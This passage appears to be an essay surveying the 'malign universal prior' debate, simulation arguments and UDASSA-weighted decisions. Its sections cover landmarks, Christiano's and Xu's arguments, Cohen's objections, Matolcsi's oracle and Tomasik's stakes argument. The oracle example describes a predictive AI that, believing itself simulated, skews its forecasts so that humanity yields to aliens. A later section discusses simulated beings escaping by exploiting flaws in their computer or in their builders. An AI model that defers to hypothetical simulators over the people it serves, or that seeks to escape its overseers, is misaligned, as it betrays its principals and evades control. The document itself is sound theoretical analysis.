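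*Algorithmic Asubjective Anthropics* argues that physically hotter worlds are not simpler, because a program has to update fast-moving atoms more often. This is a good reason not to give hot worlds extra measure. But a landmark can be complex in itself if it is the most extreme example of something that takes few bits to define.

Extreme cold may make humanity easier to locate. In a comment under *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi says that the coldest spot in the universe's history is, as far as anyone knows, one that people made. A program could define temperature, find that spot, and then go a certain distance and number of years from it to reach Matolcsi at his desk. Picking out one second in a century takes about 32 bits, and picking out one square metre of the Earth's surface takes about 49. If finding the coldest spot takes 40 bits, the whole pointer takes 121. The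 plain coordinates in the previous section took about 277 bits, not counting the time. Humanity may not keep the record, since aliens with better refrigeration could produce colder spots.

How much this protects the agent depends on where the simulators put their computer. Suppose they live in another universe with equally simple laws, and that reading a mind out of a computer adds 30 bits to the pointer. The table shows the simulated copy's measure divided by the unsimulated copy's.

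| | Agent at an ordinary place (200 bits) | Agent near the coldest spot (121 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation at an ordinary place (230 bits) | 2^-30 | 2^-109 |
| Simulation at a landmark (90 bits) | 2^110 | 2^31 |

If only the simulators have a landmark, their 30-bit disadvantage becomes an overwhelming lead. If the agent has one too, the lead shrinks to a factor of 2^31, or about two billion. By the yielding condition, the agent then refuses to yield if it would lose over two billion times as much outside the simulation as it would gain inside. The loss could be that large if the agent's decision affects the future of many galaxies.

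The agents with the most to lose may also be the easiest to locate. Matolcsi allows that a species' crucial millennium could have a short description, and what comes after it could provide one. A civilization that spreads from star to star changes a growing sphere of space, and the centre of that sphere shows where and when the expansion began. The sphere would therefore mark the location of the people who made the decisive choices just before the expansion. It would be a larger landmark than any obelisk, and nobody would have to build it for that purpose. But simulators with vast resources have probably spread across the stars too. They could put their computer at the centre of their own sphere, and would need only some extra bits to specify the time since their expansion began.

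### Finding the same thing again

A short pointer to one copy of a mind can also help a program find the others. A commenter called Kaarel made this point about Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance from randomly moving atoms. Long after the stars have burned out, they would form extremely rarely, but if that era lasts forever, they would still infinitely outnumber the brains that evolved. An agent that counts every brain equally should then expect to be a Boltzmann brain.

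Matolcsi had thought that UDASSA solved this problem. A particular brain takes so long to form by chance that specifying when it appears would take roughly as many bits as the brain has atoms. A human brain has about 10^26 atoms, so its measure would be practically zero. But Kaarel pointed out that a program can locate the ordinary brain and then search for its first copy in the soup of atoms after the universe's heat death. This takes only a small, constant number of extra bits, however long the wait.

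Matolcsi accepted the point and corrected his post. If the constant is 20 bits, the Boltzmann brain has about a millionth of the ordinary brain's measure. He thinks this is still small enough to ignore, since there is little anyone can do for a Boltzmann brain. Kaarel was less comfortable with this. Some universal machines search the soup by default, so a program needs extra bits to avoid the search. An agent using one of those machines would favour the hypothesis that it is a Boltzmann brain, and further observation would never correct this.

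The shortcut works for simulations too. If the simulators live in the agent's own universe, a program can find the agent and then search for a copy of it running on a computer. If this search adds 20 bits to the program, an exact copy has at least about a millionth of the original's measure, however remote the computer is. Unlike a Boltzmann brain, the copy can get a reward from the simulators.

The same reasoning also helps the agent. When simulators put a copy beside an obelisk, a program can find the copy and then search for the same agent outside a computer. If the pointer to the copy takes 90 bits and the search takes another 20, the original has a pointer of at most 110 bits, however remote it is. The simulated copy therefore has at most about a million times the original's measure.

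This limit should also apply to large numbers of copies, because any program that finds a copy can use the same 20 bits to find the original. The previous section treated the original's measure as fixed, so its gains from copying would be too high for simulators in the agent's own universe. But the limit depends on the guess of 20 bits, and it does not protect an agent whose simulators live in another universe. In that case, a program that finds a copy would also need the laws of the agent's universe to find the original, unless the simulators' computer contains a full set for it to read.

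Kaarel also described a way to influence a predictor without simulating anyone. Suppose the predictor uses the universal prior to guess what it will see next. Aliens could build giant antimatter statues that encode its past observations, followed by whatever they want it to expect. If the statues are easy enough to find, the shortest program that fits the predictor's data may read them.

An agent that cares about consequences is harder to influence in this way. Under Finney's definition, a brain snapshot carved on a statue adds to the measure of that moment, because a program can print the snapshot by reading the carving. But the agent's choice has no effect on the carving, so the agent has nothing to gain or lose there.

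### Rejecting UDASSA or accepting the obelisks

Nelson counted the arrow as a reason to reject UDASSA, along with any other view that calls for bizarre and self-destructive behaviour here and now. Matolcsi similarly finds a theory suspect if following it would mean pouring his resources into outbuilding his neighbours. He also finds it strange that anyone could change how real things are by building an obelisk. Nobody at the party would notice a difference, and the party would become less real if aliens in a distant galaxy made their own obelisk a metre taller.

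This second objection works only if measure is a degree of reality. If measure is how much the agent cares, the aliens change the agent's priorities when they build higher, without changing anything about the party. It may be foolish for the agent's priorities to change this way, but it isn't mysterious. Such an agent could also refuse to count landmarks that someone built on purpose.

The case for accepting the obelisks is that they follow from the same rule that keeps UDASSA's total finite. Dai had already given up the view by then, but he still asked how anyone could be so certain that the intuition against the arrow was correct. But other weightings also have finite totals. Matolcsi suggests giving half the weight to the most dramatic universe, a quarter to the next, and so on, and finds this about as compelling as simplicity. If he weighted moments the same way, civilizations would have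 a reason to stage dramas. Any weighting that depends on something people can change gives them a reason to change it, so the race alone is weak evidence against UDASSA in particular.

Kaarel's shortcut seems more damaging because it weakens one of the main reasons for adopting UDASSA, which was that Boltzmann brains would have practically no measure. With the shortcut, they have perhaps a millionth of an ordinary brain's measure, and the exact figure depends on the choice of universal machine. Matolcsi finds even a millionth unreasonable.

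Whether the agent uses UDASSA matters more to simulators than whether UDASSA is right. An agent that adopted the weighting only to keep its sums finite will still give extra weight to a computer beside an obelisk, unless someone has changed the rule to prevent this.

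## Simulators who live in a universe with simpler laws

Simulators whose laws of physics take as many bits as the agent's need many copies or a good location to gain more measure than the agent's own universe gives it. Simulators with shorter laws start with more measure. Suppose the agent's laws take 200 bits and the simulators' take 150. Everything in the simulators' universe shares a measure of up to 2^-150, which is 2^50 times the agent's 2^-200. Gaining the same 50-bit advantage by copying would take about a quadrillion copies.

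In 2016, Christiano described how beings in such a universe could use this advantage. Life evolves there, spreads, and works out the laws of physics in its universe. The inhabitants see that these laws are short, so what they build can have a high measure under the universal prior. They simulate other universes until they find an agent that uses the prior to make an important decision. They compute what that agent observes and put the result where a short pointer can specify it. A program for all this doesn't have to describe the simulators or their computers, because the laws produce them.

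The agent's moment of experience now has two descriptions, one direct and one that goes through the simulators' universe. Christiano was discussing an agent that predicts what it will see next, but both descriptions also matter for an agent that uses the prior to decide how much to care about each world.

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu illustrates how an indirect description can be shorter than a direct one. Xu imagines a version of the programming language Python in which programmers have to type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python's "exec" command runs any text in quotation marks as a program. Typing "exec" takes 40 characters, but each letter of the quoted program then takes only one. A program of a thousand letters shrinks from 10,000 characters to a little over 1,040. A description that goes through a simple universe full of simulators might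 be shorter in a similar way.

### Comparing the two descriptions

The two lengths are

direct description = agent's laws + pointer to the agent

description through the simulators = simulators' laws + pointer to their output + C,

where C is the number of bits needed to single out this agent among everyone the simulators imitate.

Suppose the agent's laws and pointer take 200 bits each, so the direct description takes 400. The simulators' laws take 150 bits, and the pointer to the landmark where they put their output takes 60, for a total of 210. If they imitate a million agents equally, C is 20 and the whole description takes 230 bits. They could imitate about 2^190 agents before the two descriptions were equally long.

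C could also be much larger. If the simulators imitated everything in every universe in proportion to its measure, singling out the agent would still take 400 bits, in addition to the 210 bits for the simulators themselves. Describing the agent through the simulators is therefore shorter than describing it directly only if they save more than 210 bits by being selective. For example, if the agents they imitate have only 2^-250 of the total measure, C falls from 400 to 150. The description then takes 360 bits, 40 fewer than the direct one.

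A much smaller difference would be enough to settle the matter:

| Description through the simulators | Simulated measure ÷ unsimulated measure | Chance that the agent is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits shorter | 1,048,576 | 99.9999% |
| 10 bits shorter | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| Same length | 1 | 50% |
| 10 bits longer | 1/1,024 | 0.1% |
| 20 bits longer | 1/1,048,576 | 0.0001% |

If the simulators have a 20-bit lead, the agent does what they want unless it would lose over a million times as much outside the simulation as it would gain inside. If they are 20 bits behind, it complies only if the gain is over a million times the loss.

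Nobody can estimate these lengths to within 20 bits, so an agent may have to act without knowing which description is shorter. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the simulators' description is 20 bits shorter and a 90% chance that it is 20 bits longer. If the agent treats measure as probability, it should assign about a 10% chance to being simulated. It should then accept Matolcsi's offer of ten planets for one, since 10% of ten planets is slightly more than 90% of one. Simulators can therefore gain from the agent's uncertainty even if their description is longer.

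### How short a universe could be

Xu estimates the simulators' side using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Versions by programmers who compete to write the shortest code range from 6 to 96 bytes. Xu allows 8 more bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for a rule about which cell to read and how often. With the shortest version of the game, the total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. To be safe, Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits.

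The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate. Eight bytes can describe any pattern in an eight-by-eight square of cells. Xu points out that a pattern of only 10 cells can grow forever, and that a pattern of 12 cells copies itself in a related game. But both fall far short of a civilization that simulates other universes.

A universe with short laws can still contain a huge amount of computation. One short program runs every possible program by running the first for one step, then the first two for a step each, then the first three, and so on. But simulators need computing power they can control, and it is less clear how many bits that takes.

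Xu then points out that the simulators can concentrate on agents whose universal machine makes the simulators' universe especially short to describe. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a machine, which would save 20 to 30 bits. If only one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence, ignoring the others saves another 10 bits. The total of 30 to 40 bits is less than even the low estimate of 80 bits for the simulators' universe, so they would need to save more in some other way.

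Xu expects the simulators to have plenty of bits to spare in describing their universe. The agent's observations include the facts that it is using the universal prior, with a particular machine, for an important decision. Xu puts the length of these observations at a megabyte or more, or about eight million bits, compared with 8,000 bits for a universe. A commenter on Xu's post objected that the simulators' explanation has to be shorter than the shortest direct explanation of the observations, not the raw data. Xu replied that the megabyte was already the length of the shortest description.

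This answers the objection about raw data, but the simulators still have to single out the agent, and that could take most of the same megabyte. They win if being selective saves just 1% of it, because 80,000 bits is ten times the length of the longest universe description in Xu's range. Xu's estimate doesn't show whether they can save that much.

### Picking one person out of a crowd

Another commenter on Xu's post complained that a purely verbal argument makes it hard to count how many simple universes contain simulators and how many agents there are for them to influence. One sceptic tried to work out the description lengths, expecting them to count against the simulators, and was surprised to find that they favoured the simulators.

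A person who lives for 80 years and takes in ten million bits a second would accumulate over 10^16 bits of memories. Writing out the state of the Earth would take around 10^51 bits, or roughly one per electron. Again, a shorter description generates the universe from its laws, which might take a few hundred bits, and then points to the person.

The pointer has to describe the kind of thing to look for. This might take under a few thousand bits for a simple computer, or 100 million for a human, based on the amount of working DNA. The pointer then has to pick out one individual from all the others of that kind, in every quantum branch of history, which could easily take more than 100 million bits. Someone who spends three years listening to a Geiger counter that either clicks or stays silent each second has nearly that many random bits in memory.

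The simulators' laws and their pointer to a conspicuous place should be about as short as the agent's laws, so the main difference is in singling out the individual. If only one person in the universe ever uses the universal prior for a decision, specifying the universe is almost enough to single out that person, and the simulators win by around 100 million bits. If everyone uses the prior, the simulators save no bits by ignoring people who don't, and they probably lose. But someone distinctive, such as the first person to use the prior for a crucial decision, would still be easy to single out.

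The sceptic was about 85% confident that the simulators would win. A clever way of writing the laws of physics around an observer could reverse the result by making the direct description much shorter. The sceptic also thought the result mattered little in practice, because nobody has a machine that can compute the universal prior.

But the calculation seems to count the quantum branches on only one side. If random clicks split a person into 2^100,000,000 versions with different memories, the first person to use the prior also has that many versions. The simulators then also need 100,000,000 bits to specify which version they are imitating. They could imitate only a few versions, but then almost every version would be free of their influence.

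With the branches on both sides, simulators save much less by ignoring everyone who doesn't use the prior. Roughly a hundred billion people have ever lived, so if each branch has one user, the saving is about 37 bits. Simulators may also save the bits a direct pointer uses to describe what kind of thing to look for. Whether they win then depends largely on how many bits that description takes.

### Predictoria and Adversaria

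Cole Wyeth doubted Christiano's argument for years, but partly changed his mind after several researchers explained it to him at a conference. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he calls the agent's universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria.

Wyeth had thought that if the universal prior gave a lot of weight to being in a simulation, we should probably do so too. He changed his mind because the prior does not assume that observations belong to a thinking being. A program can also print what happens inside a star or a cloud of dust, so picking out a brain or a robot takes extra bits. Adversaria's inhabitants imitate only decision makers, so their output already excludes stars and dust. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, attributes most of the simulators' advantage to those extra bits.

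The simulators' description also has to specify Predictoria's laws to single out one agent there, so those bits cancel in the comparison. The remaining difference is between the bits needed to specify Adversaria's laws and the bits needed to point to an intelligent being. Wyeth isn't sure which is larger, but he argues that pointing to an intelligent being can't take many more bits than specifying Adversaria's laws, because those laws produce intelligent life that fills its universe and so provide a short definition of intelligence.

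For example, a program could generate Adversaria, look at what lives there, and then search Predictoria for something similar. If Adversaria's laws take 150 bits and the comparison takes 40, pointing to intelligence takes at most 190 bits. The simulators can therefore gain at most 40 bits, minus the length of the pointer to their output. If that pointer takes 20 bits, they lead by at most 20 bits, which would give them about a million times as much weight. If it takes 60 bits, they are at least 20 bits behind.

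A program that finds the simulated copy may then be able to find the original, as it could when both were in one universe. To imitate an agent in Predictoria, the simulators probably need to store Predictoria's laws in their computer, where the program could read them. If finding the original this way takes 30 more bits than pointing to the copy, the copy's lead of 170 bits would shrink to 30. The simulators could try to prevent this by encrypting the laws or spreading them across distant computers.

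Wyeth still has many doubts about the argument. It requires Adversaria to have short laws that still produce intelligent life, and inhabitants who care a great deal about other universes and have plenty of computing power. It also requires Predictoria to be computable, and someone there to be able to work out what the simulators want. Even if all this holds, he doesn't think Adversaria wins by much, and he guesses that the prior is safe in practice. He compares the argument to inferring, from the fact that one thinks, that there is a God who takes a personal interest in minds.

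Some of these doubts reduce the simulators' lead less than one might expect. If one simple universe in a thousand meets all the conditions, specifying a suitable one takes about ten extra bits. If only one in a billion does, it takes about 30. The argument fails only if some condition is impossible to meet, or if suitable universes are so rare that the extra bits needed to specify one cancel the lead.

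Wyeth also worries that simulators appear late in their universe's history, since a pointer to a very late time may be long. If the pointer simply counts elapsed time, specifying a moment a billion times later takes about 30 more bits. But Xu notes that some huge numbers have short descriptions, and that a direct pointer to a human also has to specify a late time. Instead of specifying a time, a program could wait for a signal that would almost never occur by accident, such as the first thousand binary digits of pi appearing in a particular cell. The simulators could send it whenever they were ready.

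### What the search costs the simulators

Simulators have to search an enormous number of universes to find the agents they want to influence. There are about 3 × 10^60 possible programs of up to 200 bits, and each further bit doubles the number. One commenter on Xu's post imagined every atom in our universe testing one program per Planck time (about 10^-43 seconds) until the universe's heat death. That would be enough to test all programs of up to about 800 bits. But simulating a universe until it contains an important decision takes vastly more than one step, so simulators would need shortcuts or a universe with far more computing power than ours.

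Xu treats the search as using a roughly fixed amount of resources, which simulators can spread over many targets. Christiano similarly argues that they can do the computation once and then put the result in many places. Suppose the search uses all the resources of a galaxy with a hundred billion stars. If it finds a billion agents worth influencing, it uses the resources of about 100 stars per agent. Imitating a billion agents equally adds 30 bits to C, so splitting the effort makes sense only if the simulators already had a lead of more than 30 bits.

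Some of the work is harder to share. If an agent's observations depend on the exact details of its history, the simulators have to reproduce that history precisely. Christiano thought this might be the hardest part. An approximate simulation might be enough to learn what kinds of agents exist, but it wouldn't match the memories of any particular agent.

Simulators can also reduce the resources they expect to use by randomly deciding whether to act. In Christiano's example, they act with a probability of only 1%, which cuts expected resource use to a hundredth and adds just under 7 bits to the description. If they began with a 20-bit lead, they still have over 10,000 times the measure of the unsimulated agent.

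Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who wrote a detailed response to Christiano, did not see how this could help. He argued that if a $100 pair of shoes is too expensive, paying $1 for a 1% chance of getting them is no better. Christiano answered that influence is not proportional to measure. Simulators with 1,000 times as much measure as the rival explanation have 99.9% of the total. If they halve the chance that they act, they still have 99.8%.

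The yielding condition supports Christiano here, because the simulators gain nothing from measure beyond what makes the agent comply. With equal stakes and a 20-bit lead, they could cut their probability of acting to nearly one in a million. With a lead of only 5 bits, they have 32 times the agent's unsimulated measure. Acting 1% of the time would reduce this to 0.32 times, and the agent would refuse, so Cohen's comparison with the shoes is closer to the truth when the lead is small.

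Even a scheme that uses few resources is worth running only if the simulators care about what happens in the agent's universe. Suppose they weight worlds by simplicity, as the agent does. If the laws of the agent's universe are 50 bits longer than theirs, that universe matters to them about a quadrillionth as much as their own. If the agent gave them a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, it would be worth about as much to them as a ten-thousandth of a star at home, far less than the 100 stars per agent that they used for the search in the example above.

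So the simulators have to value the agent's universe more than this weighting suggests. In Christiano's story they do, because they see nothing especially meaningful about short laws and suspect that the agent lives somewhere more important. They gain from the difference between their weighting and the agent's. A commenter on Wyeth's post similarly described the scheme as a bad trade for the agent, which gives up its own universe because it overweights a simpler one.

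### Cohen's objections

Cohen also doubted that simulators could know where to put their output. He pictured the universe as a computer that does its work on some tapes and writes its output on another. The inhabitants can't tell from the work tapes what the computer is writing on the output tape. In one of his examples, the computer has 80 instructions about output, and each could be to write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. There are 3^80 combinations, so the inhabitants are missing about 127 bits, and being more intelligent doesn't help them get this information.

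Christiano replied that a direct description of the agent faces the same problem, because very few output rules read what a camera on Earth records. For illustration, he supposed that a fraction 2^-1000 of rules read a particular camera, while 2^-600 read the highest-energy events in the universe. An advanced civilization could control those events and could also write its message in many other places.

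Cohen's objection is much weaker under UDASSA because there is no single true output rule to guess. Every pointer counts, and shorter ones count more. Simulators need to know which pointers are short on the agent's universal machine, and they might learn this by studying the agent.

He had another objection that seems harder to answer. If it takes few bits to pick out important agents, a program could search for them directly, without any simulators. Cohen gave rough numbers for both routes:

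| What the program has to specify | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A universe where beings with goals evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| That the output has not started before they evolve | 18 | 10–30 |
| That they guess correctly where the output comes from | 40 | 18–150 |
| That they decide to imitate important agents | 15 | 8–35 |
| That they later depart from the truth to gain influence | 5 | 1–12 |
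| Total through the simulators | 96 | |
| A direct search for important agents | 30 | 18–100 |

On the best guesses, the direct search is 66 bits ahead. It would give the extra measure to unsimulated agents, so making an important decision would no longer be a reason to expect to be in a simulation. After more discussion, Cohen lowered the 40 bits for guessing the output to 25, which still left the direct search 51 bits ahead. He thought each best guess had a 50% chance of being within its range after another hour's work, and the ranges are wide enough to reverse the result.

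Christiano thought it was simpler to search for something that a civilization had made to be found. "Find the pattern that appears most often" looks shorter than "find an observer whose predictions are important", because it doesn't require defining an observer, a prediction or importance. He also pointed out that assigning 15 bits to the decision to imitate agents and 5 to departing from the truth implied that only about one civilization in a million would try the whole scheme, which he found surprisingly low but not indefensible.

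Cohen's first impression was that searching for messages and searching for important agents were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. Even a difference that small could change the chance of being simulated from 50% to over 99%. Christiano's point about definitions seems right for a program that starts from nothing. But if a simple universe provides a short definition of intelligence, as Wyeth argues, that universe might also help a direct search define importance.

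### Estimating lengths by intuition

Several critics have complained that intuitive estimates of description length are very easy to get wrong, and computer science offers little hope of checking them. Neth (2022) explains in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the universal prior is not computable. Finding a 300-bit program for something shows that its shortest description takes at most 300 bits, but there is no general method for showing that a shorter program doesn't exist. Estimates on both sides can therefore fall whenever someone finds a shorter program, and a single such discovery could eliminate a 20-bit lead.

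The choice of machine can make an even bigger difference. The programs for the Game of Life that Xu lists differ in length by as much as 90 bytes, or 720 bits, although they all produce the same game. Neth notes that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulates, but this doesn't help an agent tell whether it is simulated if the simulators give its copy the same data as the original.

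An arbitrary choice of machine can help the simulators more than it hurts them, because they can study many agents and try to influence only those whose machines favour them. An agent has to use some machine, and it can't easily check every simple universe that its machine favours. Xu points out that the simulators' side of the argument requires only one such universe whose inhabitants are interested in this agent.

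## Brief simulations of a single important decision

Reproducing the history behind an agent's memories may take more computation than any other part of simulating it. Simulators could do this once, save the result, and then rerun only the hour in which the agent makes an important decision. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi argues that such simulators can outweigh the unsimulated world by running a great many short simulations, even if their universe's laws are no simpler than ours and the agent doesn't use the universal prior.

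### An honest oracle and an alien war

His example is a superintelligent oracle, a machine that honestly predicts the observable results of each choice. Neighbouring aliens demand territory, and humanity must give in or go to war. For each choice, humanity asks the oracle how likely the President is to approve of the decision ten years later. By any ordinary calculation, humanity would win the war, and the aliens' demands are costly and unjust, so approval looks more likely after a war.

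The oracle then considers whether it is in a simulation. Simulators who want to reproduce this decision need to simulate only the oracle and the data it receives, not the aliens, the President or anyone else. This takes so little computing power that there may be millions of simulations for every real crisis, and the oracle therefore concludes that it is probably in a simulation.

One likely reason to run such a simulation is to influence oracles in unsimulated worlds, which go through the same reasoning and can't tell that they are unsimulated. In the story, human values are unusual among civilizations and the aliens' values are more common, so the oracle infers that the simulators probably favour the aliens. It expects them to show it a President who disapproves if its answer leads to war, and one who approves if its answer leads humanity to give in. The oracle therefore forecasts approval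 for giving in, and humanity hands over the territory.

The oracle doesn't need to be certain that it is in a simulation. Suppose that in an unsimulated world the President has a 90% chance of approving after a war and a 20% chance after giving in, while in the simulations the chances are 5% and 95%. An oracle that sees a 50% chance of being in such a simulation forecasts 47.5% for war and 57.5% for giving in. Giving in has the higher forecast whenever the oracle puts that chance above about 44%. The simulators have to show the oracle a verdict, because an oracle this good would foresee a plan to switch the simulation off early. But they can skip the ten years and send a single fake report.

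Some readers doubted that the oracle could learn anything about the simulators' values. Almost any civilization would want computing power, so the existence of simulations is weak evidence about who runs them. Matolcsi agreed that the inference about the aliens was speculative. But he pointed out that all possible simulators would gain if humanity gave power to an AI whose job was to estimate what simulators want and then do it.

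Another reader thought the oracle made an elementary error in concluding that it was in a simulation. Matolcsi replied that it probably is in one, because most of the measure of beings like it is in simulations. A later commenter called the oracle defective because it performs well in simulations but terribly in any universe where the humans are real. If there are a million simulations for every real crisis, its forecast is right a million times and wrong once, but the wrong forecast is the only one that leads to the loss of a real planet.

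The oracle's evidence also differs from everyone else's, because each person knows that they themselves exist but can't prove it to the others. In the story, a farmer whose planet goes to the aliens asks why simulators interested only in the oracle would simulate a poor farmer in such detail. The oracle answers that this would be a good point if the farmer existed. Suppose there is one unsimulated crisis, one simulation that includes everybody, and a million that include only the oracle. The farmer should then assign a probability of 1/2 to being in the unsimulated world, while the oracle should assign about one in a million.

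Programming the oracle to assume that the humans exist would not be enough to protect them, because simulators could include all of humanity. Simulating one planet for a short time would take few resources relative to the value of influencing the future of a whole universe.

### How many simulations a civilization could run

Suppose the oracle runs on a billion watts and takes an hour to answer. If the simulators' computers are no more efficient, the energy the Sun emits in one second would power about a hundred trillion reruns.

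In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi imagined a one-in-a-billion chance that a civilization uses a billionth of its resources to simulate minds in their species' crucial millennium. By the earlier calculation, that amounts to about two billion times the energy of the sunlight that reaches the Earth in that millennium. Eight billion brains running on 20 watts each use about a millionth of that sunlight. If a simulated mind needs as much energy as a biological one, the simulators can therefore run about 2 × 10^15 times as much thinking as happens in the real millennium.

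That lead equals about 51 bits, so it disappears if the real moments have descriptions 51 bits shorter than the simulated ones. Matolcsi doubts that a short description of the real millennium would reverse the result, because the rest of space and time probably still has far more total weight, and simulators can use some of it.

Short simulations should also concentrate on whatever interests the people who run them. Matolcsi assumes, for the sake of argument, that simulators devote as many resources to simulating whole Earths as to small simulations of one or a few people. Suppose one moment in a million on a simulated Earth involves someone thinking about simulations, compared with one in a hundred in the small simulations. Someone thinking about simulations is then 10,000 times as likely to be in a small simulation as on a simulated Earth. Matolcsi puts the chance of being in a small simulation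 below 50% for someone relaxing on a beach. By this reasoning, the probability depends on what a person is doing and can change from minute to minute.

An agent might try to make itself too computationally demanding to simulate this way. One commenter suggested standing under a tree and letting the next falling leaf decide, since the weather depends on the state of the whole planet. Matolcsi replied that simulators could replace the leaf with a random number generator without losing anything, because they couldn't have traced the leaf's connections to anything else. Another reader doubted that detailed and convincing simulations would take little computation. This objection seems stronger for a person, who can look around and ask questions, than for an oracle that sees only the data its users provide.

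### Multiplying measure by stakes

Matolcsi thinks humanity's biggest mistake was to ask for a probability. In an unsimulated world, the decision about the aliens affects large parts of the universe for billions of years. In a simulation, it affects only the small amount of computing the simulators have set aside. An agent that cares about how much good it does should multiply the measure of each place by how much depends on its choice there.

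Suppose the agent's simulated copies have a million times the measure of its unsimulated copies, but the unsimulated choice affects 10^20 times as much value. Complying gains one unit in a simulation and loses 10^20 units outside. Weighted by measure, the gain is 10^6 and the loss is 10^20, so the yielding condition fails. The agent refuses, although it is 99.9999% sure it is in a simulation. To change its mind, the simulators would need over a hundred trillion times as much measure as they already have.

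Matolcsi calls this the Reverse Pascal's Wager. Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance that God exists is reason enough to believe, because the possible reward is infinite. In Matolcsi's version, simulators take the place of God. They almost certainly exist, but far more depends on our choices if they don't, so we should act as if they don't.

He applies the same reasoning to himself. While writing the 2024 post, he guessed that he was probably in one of many short branches of a simulated Earth. Most of the branches would end when he finished, perhaps with a message in the sky thanking him for his work. He would have turned down a $100 bet that the message would appear, because if he won, he would have no time to spend the money. In a longer simulation of the whole Earth, the money could do some good, and in an unsimulated world it could help humanity survive and settle other planets.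 He therefore bets mostly as if he were in the unsimulated world, whatever he thinks the odds are. An agent that cares only about its own next hour cannot use this defence, because its stakes are about the same whether or not it is in a simulation.

### When the number of copies grows with the stakes

Michael Vassar, a former president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar argument about Napoleon. Nearly everyone who believes they are Napoleon is in a mental institution, but someone who believes this should still act like Napoleon, because a great deal depends on their actions if they are right. In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), Brian Tomasik objects that this reply treats the agent as only one of its copies. If all the copies choose together, small effects in a huge number of simulations can add up to a very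 large effect.

Tomasik compares helping people and animals now with trying to improve the distant future. Helping now does some good in every simulation that includes the rest of the planet. Trying to improve the distant future does good only outside, because most simulations end too soon. Suppose a typical civilization's future holds N years of life, and its home planet holds E years of life during the crucial period. If civilizations spend a fraction F of their future on simulating such planets, there are F × N/E simulated planets for each real one. An action with local effects then reaches

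(F × N/E) × E = F × N

years of life in simulations. An action that shapes the whole future reaches N years outside. The second figure is 1/F times the first, however large N is.

The two numbers in the earlier example are therefore not independent. A civilization with a trillion times the resources has a trillion times as much to lose from a bad decision, but civilizations like it can also run a trillion times as many simulations. On Matolcsi's figures, the expected value of F is 10^-18, so the stakes outside are 10^18 times the combined stakes in all the simulations, regardless of the size of the civilizations.

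Tomasik's own figures leave a smaller margin. He guesses that simulations of planets about to settle space make up a millionth of the future. He counts an average year of future life as 10,000 times as important as a present one, because some future experiences may be extremely intense and easy to influence. He then divides by 1,000, because the distant effects of an action are hard to foresee and later generations may undo them. On these figures, the distant effects matter ten million times as much as the local ones. If the simulated fraction, F, were a hundredth instead, and future life mattered no more than present life, the local effects would matter ten times as much as the distant ones.

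These are averages over many civilizations, and simulators may focus much more on some decisions than on others. If they simulate only one important decision in a billion, each one they simulate gets a billion times an equal share of the copies. Matolcsi's margin of 10^18 then falls to 10^9. Tomasik allows for this exception but thinks it unlikely that humanity in particular is such a popular target. An oracle about to decide a war might well be such a target, since the simulators want to influence decisions that matter.

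### How short descriptions reduce the stakes

So far, every year of life has had the same weight. An agent that weights moments by simplicity may have less protection. A factor of 10^20 in the stakes offsets a difference of about 66 bits in description length. In the earlier example of landmarks, the description of a simulation beside a landmark was 110 bits shorter than that of an agent at an ordinary place. Even if the stakes were 10^20 times higher outside the simulation, the simulators would still win by a factor of about 13 trillion.

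The weighting can also shrink the stakes. If plain coordinates are the shortest pointers, each of 10^20 future lives takes as many bits to locate as the agent does now, and all of them count in full. But the agent's decision may have a much shorter pointer than the lives that follow. Suppose the shortest pointer to a future life first locates the decision and then uses another 66 bits to pick out one life from 10^20. Each life then has about 10^-20 of the decision's weight, so all of them together weigh about as much as a single life at the time of the decision. The 10^20 in the yielding condition falls to about 1, and a million-to-one lead in measure is more than enough to make the agent comply.

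Tomasik makes a related point about people in simulations. Someone might give them less weight because they are hard to locate among all the other simulations, but the same rule would reduce the weight of most lives in a crowded future. He does not estimate which would lose more. The answer matters a great deal for the defence from stakes, which is strongest when the agent gives equal weight to equally real lives and weakest when one conspicuous moment outweighs a galaxy of ordinary ones.

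### A much larger universe outside

The defence also assumes that little depends on what the agent does in a simulation. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai points out that simulated beings might be able to affect a host universe far richer than the one they seem to live in. They might find a flaw in the computer that runs them, or in the psychology of the people who built it. The simulators might also release them out of kindness, or because they want someone to talk to.

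Suppose the agent could gain 10^30 units of value by escaping into a huge host universe, and that complying raises its chance of escaping by one in a million. The expected gain from complying is then 10^24 units for each simulated copy. This exceeds the 10^20 units at stake outside the simulation, even if simulated and unsimulated copies have equal measure.

Matolcsi accepts that simulations in huge universes could be large, or could lead to large rewards outside the simulation. But he thinks this changes little, because important decisions in the huge universe itself would matter even more. If an agent's policy is to take important-looking decisions at face value, agents like it in the largest unsimulated worlds will benefit most. This argument works only if those worlds contain such agents. A universe with different physics may contain no unsimulated being that reasons as the agent does,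 in which case the agent can influence that universe only through simulations.

Even if the host universe is rich, the agent still needs some reason to think that one answer is more likely than another to get it out of the simulation. In a simulation that lasts an hour and contains only one mind, it has little chance to discover such a reason unless the simulators make an offer. Dai does not recommend acting on guesses about this either, and would rather humanity first became wise enough to work out the right answer.

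Dai's own weighting has changed. In 2010, Dai suggested that people think of themselves as all of their copies at once, and said that some might reasonably act as if only the unsimulated copy existed. Fifteen years later, Dai considered influence through simulated copies about as important as influence in unsimulated worlds. Dai thought that universes with vastly more computing power likely exist, and that simulators might have many motives besides an interest in their ancestors. Dai also thought that humanity was handling AI badly, which made the unsimulated future look less promising. Dai now writes partly for any simulators who may be reading.

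### An agent that only predicts

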